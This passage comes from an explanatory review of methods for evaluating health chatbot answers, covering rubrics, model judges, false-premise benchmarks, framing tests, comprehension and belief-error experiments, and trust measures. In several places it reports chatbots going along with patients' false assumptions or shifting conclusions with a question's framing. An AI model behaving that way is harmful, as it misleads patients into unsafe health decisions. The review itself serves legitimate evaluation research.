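Companies have since replaced the models the audit tested, which were ChatGPT 3.5 (from 2022), Grok 2, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers newer models' answers to questions about a wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers contained a statement that was "clinically inaccurate or misleading", four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none, and no answer met the criterion for potentially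 harmful advice. The questions differ too much from the audit's to compare the results, and the count again combines inaccurate statements with misleading ones.

Raters can score accuracy and completeness separately. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found answers from Copilot and Gemini highly accurate but only moderately complete. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no incorrect information in the answers of four chatbots, though several answers were incomplete. A single grade would not have shown this difference, which matters to anyone trying to fix the answers.

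### Counting what is missing

One way to count omissions is to list in advance what an answer should contain. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* did this for 60 questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes. Each question had six elements drawn from clinical guidelines, and an answer's guideline score was the percentage of them it covered. Five reviewers rated 300 answers and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.874 for the guideline score, where 1 is perfect agreement.

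OpenAI's HealthBench uses a more flexible list, in which physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each one positive or negative points. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. Suppose a rubric for the liver question gave 5 points for the correct range, 8 for explaining that a normal result does not rule out disease and 3 for advising the patient to keep the follow-up appointment. An answer that gave only the range would earn 5 of 16 points, or 31%, although it contained no false claims. If the rubric also deducted 6 points for telling the patient that a normal result means a healthy liver, an answer that gave only the range and that reassurance would score below zero.

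Rubrics did badly at catching the planted errors in Farrow's test, but they are better suited to catching omissions, because physicians can more easily list what a patient needs to hear than every mistake a model might make. Rubric ratings still depend on the questions used, and Sambara and colleagues object that HealthBench's patient questions are synthetic and so do not represent the dangerous failures that real questions produce.

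In Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark, the list consists of the actions that specialists rated, so omitting a necessary referral can count as an error. A list like this suits advice to doctors but would be incomplete for patients, because a model could recommend the right blood test and never explain what a normal result means, without being penalized.

All of these lists take experts' time. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without a list. They gave a model judge a mental health question and an answer to it, and told the judge to find anything missing that made the answer harmful or inconsistent with the medical literature. For each omission, the judge had to give an explanation, a level of harm from "none" to "high" and its confidence from 0 to 1. In a second version, another model criticised the findings and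 the judge revised them until the critic approved or they reached the limit on rounds.

The prompt told the judge to "find the smallest omission that could cause even very low level of harm". That is a much lower threshold than whether the missing information could change a reader's decision for the worse. Any answer of reasonable length leaves out some rare side effect. Anyone using this prompt would need to discard the minor findings afterwards, which is why Liu and colleagues collected the harm and confidence ratings.

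Their judges reported different average numbers of omissions, and without clinicians' labels there was no way to tell which judge was most accurate. The judges also disagreed on simpler matters, such as whether an answer recommended a clinic visit or a test, with an average kappa of 0.118. Two judges agreed 97.6% of the time on whether an answer suggested tests or specialists, but their kappa was zero because both nearly always said no and did not pick the same exceptions.

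These models were small, and stronger ones would probably do better, but the two scorers in IatroBench also disagreed about omissions. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how much they agree, which would at least warn readers when a result depends on the choice of judge.

Comparing a model judge with experts is more informative than comparing judges with each other. In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had medical experts and a model judge score the same answers, 45 in each of three languages, from 1 to 5 on completeness, safety and three other criteria. The concordance coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese.

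The judge's very poor result in Japanese may be partly due to the experts' high scores, which averaged 4.68 out of 5. When nearly every score is close to the top, there is little variation to match, and a difference in strictness is enough to make the coefficient very low. The judge's completeness scores were 0.76 points below the experts' in Japanese and 0.10 above them in Thai. Either the judge was harsher in Japanese or the experts were more generous, so a gap in completeness scores between languages doesn't show that the answers themselves differ.

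### When the patient starts from a mistake

For questions with a false premise, a clinician's reply to the patient can take the place of a list. Sambara and colleagues built MedRedFlag from 33,090 exchanges on a forum where verified clinicians answer the public. For each exchange, GPT-5 summarised the patient's question in one sentence, then summarised the question that the clinician's reply had in effect answered. If the two differed substantially, GPT-5 listed the assumptions the clinician had corrected.

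In the lymphoma example, the patient asks for the best treatments, but the clinician in effect answers a different question, whether the bump is likely to be lymphoma. Comparing the two questions shows that the patient assumed it was.

A physician checked 300 of the selected exchanges and found 7 that did not belong. The physician also checked 60 of the roughly 32,000 exchanges that the method had not selected and found one missed correction. At that rate, the method would have missed more than 500, though a single case is too little to base an estimate on. The collection may well lack many corrections, perhaps the subtler ones.

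A model judge then gave each chatbot answer two scores. The first showed whether the answer explicitly corrected a false assumption, and the second showed whether it went along with the assumption anyway. For the second score, a physician had written a specific test for each question. For the woman with diabetes and a splinter in her red toe, the test was "Does the response describe splinter removal?" An answer that did so failed, even if it also sent her to the emergency department.

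The judge agreed with physicians on 93% of labels for both scores, and using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge instead of GPT-5 made no major difference. This is far better than the agreement on omissions in general, probably because the judge only has to answer a narrow question, such as whether a text describes how to remove a splinter. A physician made the harder judgement that such a description would reinforce the woman's mistake, and the 93% agreement does not show whether that judgement was right.

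The same difficulty affects the earlier finding that some of GPT-5's corrections took up 5% of the text or less. The physicians felt that the other material "drowned out" the correction. They may be right, but 5% of a 400-word answer is 20 words, which is enough for "Do not try to remove this yourself. With diabetes and a red toe, go to an emergency department now." She might remember only those words if they came at the top of the answer, but skip them in the middle of a numbered list. The percentage is the same in both cases, and Sambara and colleagues leave it to future research to study how users respond.

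In one of their experiments, they gave the models passages retrieved from medical texts along with each question, hoping this would help. All five models became less likely to go along with the false assumption, but also less likely to correct it. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the rate of going along fell from 74% to 43%, and the rate of correcting fell from 71% to 36%. Whether patients would be better off with these answers depends on how much an explicit correction helps them and how much the unwanted instructions hurt, and neither score measures those effects.

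A high score on both counts doesn't show that a model is good. MedRedFlag contains only questions that needed redirecting, so a chatbot that challenged every patient's assumptions and never answered a question would get a perfect score. Sambara and colleagues therefore recommend using MedRedFlag alongside other tests.

### The same evidence, asked two ways

An evaluator can sometimes detect a distortion without knowing the right answer. If a model gives two people opposite answers about whether a treatment works, based on the same trials, at least one of the answers is misleading.

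In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this approach with eight models. They took treatments and conditions from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of clinical trials, and wrote questions in pairs, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The models received the same trial abstracts with both questions. A model judge then classified the outcome reported in each answer as higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or as uncertain.

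Models don't always give the same answer even to identical questions, so Yun and colleagues also asked the positive question twice. Those pairs of answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative, agreement fell to 72.0%. To test the difference they fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of agreement = β₀ + β₁ × framed

Here "framed" is 1 for a pair with one positive and one negative question, and 0 for a pair with two positive questions. The estimate of β₁ was −0.219. Since e^(−0.219) is about 0.80, opposite wording reduced the odds of agreement by about 20%.

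The effect is real but modest. The baseline may be more worrying, because nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed even though the model had seen the same question and evidence both times. Some of that disagreement may come from the judge reading the answers inconsistently, but some must come from the models. A patient who asks once can't know that asking again might have produced a different conclusion.

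Framing mattered more in longer conversations, in which the simulated patient mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then asked for confirmation, and finally announced a decision "as you recommended". Opposite framing lowered agreement by 7.7 percentage points in these conversations, compared with 3.0 for single questions. Plain language, such as "womb cancer" and "treatment after surgery" in place of the technical terms, made no detectable difference, although Yun and colleagues had expected it to make models more suggestible too. But all the models were given the right documents, and a chatbot that searches for its own evidence might find different pages for plain and technical wordings.

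They also compared the paired answers by how similar their wording was and how many of the same sources, numbers and medical terms they contained. Opposite framing made very little difference on these measures. Answers can apparently use much the same facts and still lead readers toward different conclusions, so a count of false claims could miss the problem. The test can also miss misleading answers, since a model that overstated every treatment equally, however the patient asked, would get a perfect score.

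### Sources, quality scores and reading ease

Other ratings are based on features of an answer that might make a misunderstanding more likely, such as where its links lead. In a study described in Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. They sent 540 queries from five cities and classified the 5,025 links in the answers. Of these links, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

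The researchers argue that such links may mislead because clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments often exaggerate the benefits and play down the risks. Snyder says the chatbots present information as a sort of ground truth, with a little link to a source that appears reputable. A parent who clicks may not realise the page is an advertisement. Of the links to businesses, 17.3% went to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that none of the questions had mentioned. The researchers think these clinics created pages about stem cells only to appear in searches.

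But the study classified the links rather than the claims they supported. An answer that warns against unproven treatments would add to the 23.4% if it linked to a clinic as an example, while one that oversells a treatment and cites a university would not. For-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama and only 0.8% of those from Grok, the chatbot with the most highly problematic answers in Tiller's audit. The two studies used different chatbot versions and questions, but a chatbot that avoids commercial sources can still give bad advice.

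Many medical researchers rate answers with questionnaires originally intended for leaflets and websites. The best known is DISCERN, which covers written information about treatment choices. Its questions include whether the text is balanced and whether it mentions areas of uncertainty and what would happen without treatment. These questions roughly match the ways true sentences mislead. The JAMA benchmark criteria instead cover who wrote a page, what its sources are, when it was written and who paid for it.

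In *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* (Luo, Cao and Ding, 2026), two urologists scored 60 answers with both of these instruments and two others. Such scores are easy to collect and compare, but they can reward an answer for resembling a good leaflet. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* that differences between chatbots on these instruments do not establish that one is more accurate. Their questions were about a hormonal disorder and most did not concern treatment, which limited their comparison on DISCERN.

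Reading ease is the cheapest predictor of all, because it needs no rater. Tiller and colleagues used the Flesch score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. All five chatbots averaged between 30 and 50, which is about right for a university student. The score is useful because patients who can't follow an answer may well misunderstand it, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is true. "A normal result means your liver is healthy" is false, but it scores about 72, the same as "A normal result does not rule out cirrhosis", which could save someone's life. The scores match because both sentences have 8 words and 12 syllables.

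### Predicting a reader nobody has asked

The main objection to all these ratings is that the raters never observe the effect they are rating. A hepatologist may mentally fill in a missing caveat about normal liver results without noticing, or overestimate how gullible patients are. Readers also differ, so a single grade for the text cannot be right about both of the two cancer patients who read the same advice about fat.

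High agreement between raters doesn't answer this objection. The five reviewers of the diabetes answers agreed very closely about safety (kappa 0.874), so another panel with the same instructions would probably reach similar scores. But patients might still react differently than the panel expected, because doctors with the same training may share the same wrong idea of how patients read.

Good text does not guarantee good understanding either. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, an expert who read only the models' own answers would have had little reason to expect that the models would help their users so little.

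The case for rating the text is strong and mostly practical. Liu and colleagues collected 684,000 evaluations from model judges, far more than anyone could collect from patients. Developers can run the same test on every new version before release, whereas Tiller's audit appeared fourteen months after the chatbots gave their answers. Rating the text also has an ethical advantage, because researchers don't have to show a man with liver disease a falsely reassuring answer and wait to see whether he misses his appointment. Some dangerous answers are so rare that a trial of ordinary size would be unlikely to include one.

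These advantages justify using ratings to find answers that need fixing and to compare versions of a model on the same questions, but the rate of problematic answers doesn't measure the proportion of readers misled. A model could halve that rate and still mislead the same proportion of readers, if readers had never believed the answers it improved.

Ratings would be more useful if raters named the mistake they expect readers to make. The physician who wrote the splinter test expected that some readers would try to remove the splinter themselves. A researcher could show the answer to fifty people and ask whether they would do that. If nearly all of them said they would go to hospital, the prediction would be wrong and the test would need changing. A grade of "highly problematic" doesn't specify a belief or action, so it is much harder to disprove by testing readers.

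## How is a reader's understanding tested?

Researchers commonly test understanding in four ways. They ask comprehension questions about a text, have people rate a belief before and after reading, ask for numerical estimates of a risk, or ask what people would do in an imagined situation, such as whether they would take out a splinter themselves. Researchers cannot use any of these methods to show that an answer caused a wrong belief unless they give the same test to similar people who did not read the answer.

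### Comprehension questions

A comprehension test checks whether readers understood a text. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, used one on plain-language summaries, which explain medical research to people without medical training. They took 50 scientific abstracts that already had a human-written summary and had GPT-4 write six more for each, using prompts that stressed different qualities, such as simplicity or faithfulness. The readers were 150 Americans without medical training, recruited through a website for small paid tasks. For each summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions, on the study's motivation, methods and main results, and rated the text from 1 to 5 on several qualities. They also wrote down what they remembered after the summary disappeared from the screen.

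Readers rated the AI summaries about as highly as the human ones. The only significant difference was that one of the six AI versions got lower ratings for background information. But people answered the multiple-choice questions significantly more accurately after reading the human summaries. If Guo and colleagues had asked only how easy the summaries were to understand, they would have concluded that GPT-4's summaries were as good as the human ones.

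Readers who rated a summary higher tended to answer slightly more questions correctly. Readers' confidence in their own knowledge was a worse guide to their scores. Only 21% of those who called themselves experts on a topic got more than two questions right, compared with 53% of those who had never come across it.

The memory test showed no significant difference, although the paper's discussion cites it in favour of the human summaries. The test was also crude, because it scored readers' notes by their word overlap with the summary. Someone who wrote "the drug reduced deaths" after reading that it had not would get most of the credit. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may well write clearer summaries, but inferring comprehension from ratings would still be unsafe.

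Multiple-choice scores also include lucky guesses. In a 2022 test of *Paper Plain* (2022), a reading tool for medical papers, participants answered 3.73 of 7 questions correctly on average. That sounds like about half, but each question had four options, so guessing alone would give 1.75. Suppose a reader knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest among *m* options. The expected share of correct answers is then

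p = k + (1 − k) ÷ m

and therefore

k = (p − 1/m) ÷ (1 − 1/m)

For *Paper Plain* this gives 0.38, or between two and three questions that people actually knew.

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment at Google, in which 4,563 people were randomly assigned to read difficult texts in the original, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini, or in both. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. After the same correction for guessing, with five options per question, the share of answers people knew rose from about 30% to 35%. The gain was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points before any correction.

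The formula assumes that people who don't know an answer choose at random, but misled readers have a particular wrong answer in mind, so a group of them can score below chance. The wrong options are therefore worth writing carefully. For example, a question about a normal liver test could include the option "It means that my liver is healthy", and the number of people who choose it would be more useful than the overall score.

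A more serious limitation is that the correct answer usually comes from the text. For *ReLay* (2026), a study of personalised summaries, a model wrote questions that readers could answer from the summary alone, and medical annotators chose among them. This is a fair test of whether a summary is clear, but it can't detect a clear summary that misleads. Someone who read that pancreatic cancer patients should avoid fat would be marked correct for repeating it. The man with liver disease could also answer correctly by reciting the normal range. To detect these problems, researchers have to take the correct answers from the medical evidence and ask about something the text left out.

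Open questions avoid guessing but have other problems. In pilot studies, Guidroz and colleagues found many written answers too short to be useful, perhaps because paid participants wanted to finish quickly. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, chose open questions anyway, because people can learn what to look for from a quiz given beforehand. They asked participants to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water, before and after reading about it. They had planned to subtract the number of arguments on the first list from the number on the second. But most people didn't repeat what they had already written, so a fact missing from someone's second answer is weak evidence that they have forgotten it. This made the subtraction meaningless, and the researchers counted new arguments instead.

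### Beliefs before and after

A belief rating measures what a reader thinks is true of the world, rather than what they think the text says. Researchers show people a statement and ask how strongly they believe it, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Comparing ratings from before and after reading shows how far each person's belief moved and in which direction.

Sen and Lee (2026) used such ratings in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* to study a chatbot's mistake. They recruited 120 people to talk to Drew, a chatbot designed to be friendly. After small talk about topics such as favourite dishes, Drew made a false statement about health. The false statements used were that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed what Drew had said. Later in the conversation, one group read a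 correction on a web page, another got it from Drew, and a third got it from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry. Participants then rated their belief again.

Belief fell by 2.61 points in the web page group, 2.79 in Drew's group and 3.00 in Dr. Kerry's. The differences were not statistically significant, and Sen and Lee conclude that the corrections worked equally well. That conclusion is a little too strong. Judging by their statistical tests, they analysed only 102 people, about 34 per group, and a study of that size can easily miss a small difference. The study also measured trust, and participants found Drew more credible when it corrected itself.

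The experiment can't show how much Drew misled anyone, because nobody rated the statements before Drew made them. Sen and Lee had chosen common misconceptions, so many participants may have already believed the one about spinach. Every participant also received a correction, and some of the fall in belief might have happened without it, because people who give an extreme rating the first time tend to give a more moderate one the second time. This may partly explain why belief fell most among those who had believed the statement most strongly. The rating scale also contributes, since a person who starts at 2 can fall by only one point.

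In a fuller version of the experiment, participants would give a rating before the conversation, and Drew would make the false statement to only half of them. Some of those who heard it would get no correction until after their last rating.

Researchers can skip the first rating if they assign people to groups at random and have everyone rate the same statement, because large random groups start out with similar beliefs on average. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) had 99 Polish students read one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, and the other two contained pseudoscience, such as the claim that exercise can completely replace psychotherapy in clinical depression. Students' agreement with the advice they read averaged 5.64 out of 7 for the accurate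 conversation and just over 4 for each of the others.

Each student rated only the advice they had just read, so these seemingly reassuring ratings don't show whether anyone came away believing that exercise can replace psychotherapy, or whether some believed it beforehand. If all 99 students had rated that claim, the difference between the groups would have measured the effect of reading it.

Even a well-designed rating is imprecise. A rating of 5 for the statement about spinach could mean "I'm fairly sure it's true" or "It's a good source, but not exceptional". Ratings also cover only the beliefs a researcher thought to ask about.

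### Numerical estimates and belief error

Asking readers for a numerical estimate is a more precise test, because the evidence often supports a particular value. Belief error is how far a reader's estimate is from that value, whether too high or too low.

Suppose a drug cuts the ten-year risk of a disease from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. Readers are shown an AI answer stating that the drug "halves the risk", which is true but omits the starting risk. A researcher then asks them how many people in every 100 would avoid the disease over ten years because of the drug, and the correct answer is 1.

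Suppose everyone first guesses 10. Those who read the AI answer then raise their estimate to 30, while a comparison group that didn't read it lowers theirs to 8.

| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of the AI answer | 10 | 30 | 9 | 29 | +20 |
| Comparison group | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 | −2 |

The distortion is the change in average error among readers of the answer, minus the change in the comparison group:

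20 − (−2) = 22

Although a fact-checker would find no false claim in the answer, it left its readers' estimates further from the true figure by 22 people in every 100.

Professionals also mistake relative reductions in risk for absolute ones. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* describes a scenario in which 4% of untreated patients with gum disease lose several teeth. Treatment reduces that risk by 25%, or by 50% when combined with antibiotics, so it spares 1 or 2 patients in 100. Many dentists thought it would spare 25 or 50 in 100, although the researchers had told them the starting risk.

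In the invented example, all the readers are wrong in the same direction. Real estimates are more scattered, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the estimates are averaged. The correct answer to the earlier question, how many in 100 people with an abnormal liver result have a healthy liver, is 20. If half the readers say 0 and the other half say 40, the average estimate is exactly right, but every reader is wrong by 20. The researcher therefore has to calculate the size of each reader's error, ignoring its direction, before averaging.

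For *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (2026), Farmer, Freeman and colleagues worked with the BBC in March 2019 to publish two versions of a news story about a study that linked eating mushrooms with a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment. One version said that people who ate more than two portions a week had a 50% lower risk. The other said that about 9 in 100 of them had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate less than one portion. The researchers analysed survey responses from 1,093 readers.

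Of the readers who had seen only the 50% figure, 189 estimated the two underlying risks, and 97% of them were wrong. Thirty even gave mushroom eaters the higher risk. For the risk of 19 in 100, the average error was 16.1, compared with 5.6 among readers who had seen the actual numbers and only had to remember them. The group's median estimates did not reveal these errors, because they were 17 and 9, very close to the true 19 and 9.

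Farmer and colleagues show that the 50% version left people much less accurate than the other version did, but not that it distorted their understanding, because nobody estimated the risks without reading the story. People who had never heard of the study might also have been wrong by 16, in which case the story neither improved nor worsened readers' understanding.

Their survey also shows that asking readers a question can change how they rate a story. People who had seen only the 50% figure normally found the story as easy to understand as everyone else. But if the researchers first asked them to estimate the risks, they rated it harder to understand, probably because they noticed what they didn't know. A baseline question could have the same effect and make participants read more carefully than an ordinary patient would.

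The wording of the question also matters. Farmer and colleagues asked readers of the other version how much lower the risk was for mushroom eaters. The most common answer was 10, which is correct in percentage points, but the researchers meant the relative reduction, which was 53%. Asking "How many people in every 100?" is less ambiguous.

Average error also rises when people are merely confused and their estimates scatter. Researchers should report the average estimate alongside it, to show whether readers' estimates were mostly too high, mostly too low or spread out on both sides of the true value. Many important beliefs are not numerical, such as whether a lump needs a doctor's attention this week.

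### Choices and intentions

To test beliefs like that, researchers can describe a situation and ask people what they would do. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* reports such a test with general practitioners, using the same numbers as the invented drug. The doctors imagined being a 55-year-old woman. When asked, 68% said they would take medication to cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, but only 18% said they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%.

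The difference shows that wording can change a decision, which is often what matters most. But it doesn't show what any of the doctors believed. A doctor who said yes to the 50% version may have greatly overestimated the benefit, or may have estimated it correctly and thought it worth a daily pill. The 98% version could also mislead, by making a treatment that prevents half of these deaths seem trivial. One way to find out what doctors believed is to ask them for a numerical estimate along with their choice.

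Another way to test understanding is to vary the size of the benefit. Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008) did this with 1,519 people in Denmark in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*. Each person heard about an imaginary drug that reduced the risk of a heart attack by between 10% and 60%, and half of them also heard the starting risk. If people accept the drug as readily at 10% as at 60%, the number probably has little effect on their choice.

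Asking readers for their reasons also helps. For *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India read conversations about three diseases with two chatbots, one that followed medical guidelines and one that gave advice in line with local norms. The researchers asked which chatbot's advice participants would accept and why. The choice alone can't show whether someone who rejects the guideline misunderstood it or understood it but found it impossible to follow at home.

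Asking people what they intend to do tests their understanding even less directly. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. Participants either read one text (an unrelated short story, a text by medical experts or a message from GPT-4.1) or talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. Before and after, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have a stool test or a colonoscopy within a year.

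The expert text raised the intention to have a stool test by 7.5 points more than the short story did, the AI message by 12.9 and the chatbot by 13.8. For colonoscopy, the AI did no better than the expert text. Two clinicians checked a sample of 100 AI messages and found all of them accurate. The AI did well by the usual standards of accuracy and effect on intention.

The trial mainly measured intentions and did not test what people had learned. Its other measures included how empathetic the messages were and how comfortable people felt about discussing screening with a doctor. The single AI messages relied more on social pressure, such as reminders of family responsibility, than on facts. Someone could become much keener to have a stool test without learning that the test can miss a cancer. Participants' ratings of 13 possible reasons for avoiding screening didn't change, so it is unclear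 which beliefs, if any, led to the new intentions.

Better understanding can lower the number of people who go for screening. In *A decision aid to support informed choice about bowel cancer screening*, Smith and colleagues tested a decision aid, a guide to the options and their consequences, on adults with little formal education who were considering screening. It improved their knowledge but reduced uptake, so the guide would have looked like a failure if the researchers had measured only uptake. In *Effectiveness of a decision aid for promoting colorectal cancer screening in Spain*, knowledge improved clearly at both clinics, but the evidence for a change in intention to be screened was weak at one and absent at the other.

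Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, measured knowledge, attitude, and intention or uptake separately, then combined them into a measure of informed choice. On such a measure, a woman who understands the test and decides against it can count as a success. Researchers who test chatbots could do the same with only a few extra questions.

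### What should the comparison group receive?

Researchers randomly assign people to a group that reads an AI answer or to a comparison group, because they can't observe the same person both with and without the answer. The result depends on what the comparison group reads.

Giving the comparison group nothing shows whether the answer had any effect. It is usually better to give them something irrelevant that takes about as much time and effort, like the short story in the screening trial. But even a mediocre answer may compare well with no answer.

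Another trial, reported in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), included 1,297 parents whose children had not had the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, or who weren't sure whether their children had. Some parents got no message, some read official health material for at least three minutes, and the rest spent at least three minutes with one of two versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. Compared with no message, the chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 and 0.33 standard deviations. The official material raised it more, by 0.53.

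For AI Overviews, the natural comparison is an ordinary page of search results, since that is what people would otherwise have seen. Suppose the correct answer is still 1. People who read nothing about the invented drug stay at an estimate of 10, people who read ordinary search results reach 3, and people who read an AI Overview reach 6. The error is then 9 with no reading, 2 with ordinary results and 5 with the overview. The overview improves on reading nothing, but it causes a distortion of 3 compared with ordinary results.

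Yu and Karatoprak Ersen compared 194 people who used either a search engine or a chatbot. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they listed or how well they explained their opinions. The topics were old debates such as school uniforms, where most people already know the main arguments, so the result may not apply to an unfamiliar diagnosis. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also cite experiments by Melumad and Yun, with over 10,000 participants, in which people learned less deeply from language models than from web searches.

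An expert text sets a higher standard. It shows how much better an answer could have been, but few patients would have found such a text. The choice of standard also helps to explain why Guo and colleagues' results look so different from those of Guidroz and colleagues at Google. Guo and colleagues found that AI summaries did worse than summaries people had written for the public, whereas Guidroz and colleagues found that AI simplifications did better than the difficult originals. A patient who would otherwise struggle through a scientific abstract might therefore benefit from an AI version, while one who already has a good summary might not.

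Researchers can also give the comparison group the same answer with one fault corrected. The two BBC stories differed only in how they presented the risk, so that must explain the difference in readers' errors. The same method can trace a wrong belief to a particular sentence or omission. For example, one group could read only the normal range for a liver test, while another reads the same range with a warning that a normal result doesn't rule out disease. If the second group is much less likely to skip a follow-up appointment, leaving out the warning was harmful.

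Random assignment works only if people stay in the study. In the HPV trial, 39 and 33 parents in the two chatbot groups began the session but didn't give a final rating, compared with 11 in the group that got no message and 9 in the group that read the official material. If the parents who gave up on the chatbot were the ones it annoyed, the chatbot would look more persuasive than it was. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing ratings statistically, which helps but can't recover what those parents thought.

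The groups being compared may also differ by chance, especially in small studies. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), participants playing patients discussed a hospital discharge note with either a chatbot or a human and then took a comprehension test. Before the conversation, the researchers gave each participant a short health literacy test, which makes it possible to check whether one group was already better at understanding medical information.

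### Testing again later

Most of these tests take place within minutes of reading, but patients often act days or weeks later. In the HPV trial, parents who had read the official material or talked to the more conversational chatbot still had a higher intention to vaccinate after 15 days than parents who received no message. After 45 days, only the official material had a detectable effect, which had shrunk to 0.17 standard deviations. By then the researchers had ratings from only 893 of the 1,297 parents, so they could have missed a small lasting effect of the chatbots. None of the groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who received no message.

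A distortion could fade in the same way, in which case it would matter only to people who act at once. It could also grow if readers remember a striking phrase and forget the qualification. Someone who reads that a drug "halves the risk, from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100" may answer correctly at first but remember only the halving a month later. Guidroz and colleagues tested some people without letting them look back at the text, and the benefit of simplification remained. But those people answered straight after reading, so the result is little evidence of what they would know a month later.

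The best time for a second test depends on the decision. It matters what someone with chest pain believes in the next few minutes, and what the man with a normal liver result believes when his follow-up appointment is due. The comparison group has to take the later test too, because both groups will have talked to doctors and relatives and read other things in the meantime.

Ethics limits how long researchers can track a participant's false belief. At the end of their experiment, Sen and Lee told all participants which statements had been wrong and gave them accurate material about nutrition. This was right, but it meant that nobody could find out how long people would have gone on believing Drew about the spinach.

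## How is trust measured, and when is it misplaced?

Researchers measure trust separately from understanding, but they use the word for three different things. *Stated trust* is how much people say they trust an answer or the system that wrote it. *Reliance* means acting on the answer. The third is trust in doctors and health bodies, which may rise or fall after people use AI.

How much people say they trust chatbots doesn't always match whether they follow a chatbot's advice. Someone who says he distrusts chatbots may still follow one's advice at two in the morning because he can't reach a doctor.

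### Comparing trust with accuracy

More trust helps people if the answers are right and harms them if the answers are wrong. Sen and Lee's participants, for example, found the chatbot Drew more credible when it corrected itself, but whether that was good for them depends on how often Drew would be right afterwards. Belief error compares a reader's estimate with the evidence, and trust needs a similar comparison:

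- Trust calibration = average trust in right answers − average trust in wrong answers.
- Over-reliance = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers.
- Under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers.

Suppose three people ask a chatbot the same 20 health questions, and it gets 16 right and 4 wrong. Each person rates their trust in every answer from 1 to 7 and then decides whether to follow it.

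| | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust calibration | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Carla | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

Anna's average trust is 6, Carla's is 5.2 and Ben's is 4. Ben is equally cautious about right and wrong answers, so he misses half the good advice and still follows half the bad. Carla can mostly tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with Anna, she rejects two more right answers and three more wrong ones. This leaves her much better off than Anna if one of the wrong answers said to stay at home with chest pain, but worse off if the errors were trivial and the good advice she rejected was urgent.

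Forecasters use "calibration" in a slightly different sense. If 80% of the answers are right and Anna gives each one an 80% chance of being right, they would call her well calibrated, even though she couldn't tell which answers to ignore.

Researchers also need to distinguish relying on an answer from already agreeing with it. If Ben already meant to rest his sprained ankle and the chatbot recommends rest, he acts in line with the answer without relying on it. Researchers can ask people for a decision, show them the answer and ask again, then count only the cases in which the answer disagreed with the first decision.

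### Questionnaires about trust

Many studies measure trust with a single question that the researchers wrote themselves. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed a tested alternative, described in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They had GPT-4.1 write 60 candidate statements, cut these to 28 with statistical software and kept the ten that a panel of experts found most relevant. People rate each statement from 1 to 5. Half of the statements are about trust, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and half are about distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks". The short version has two statements of each kind.

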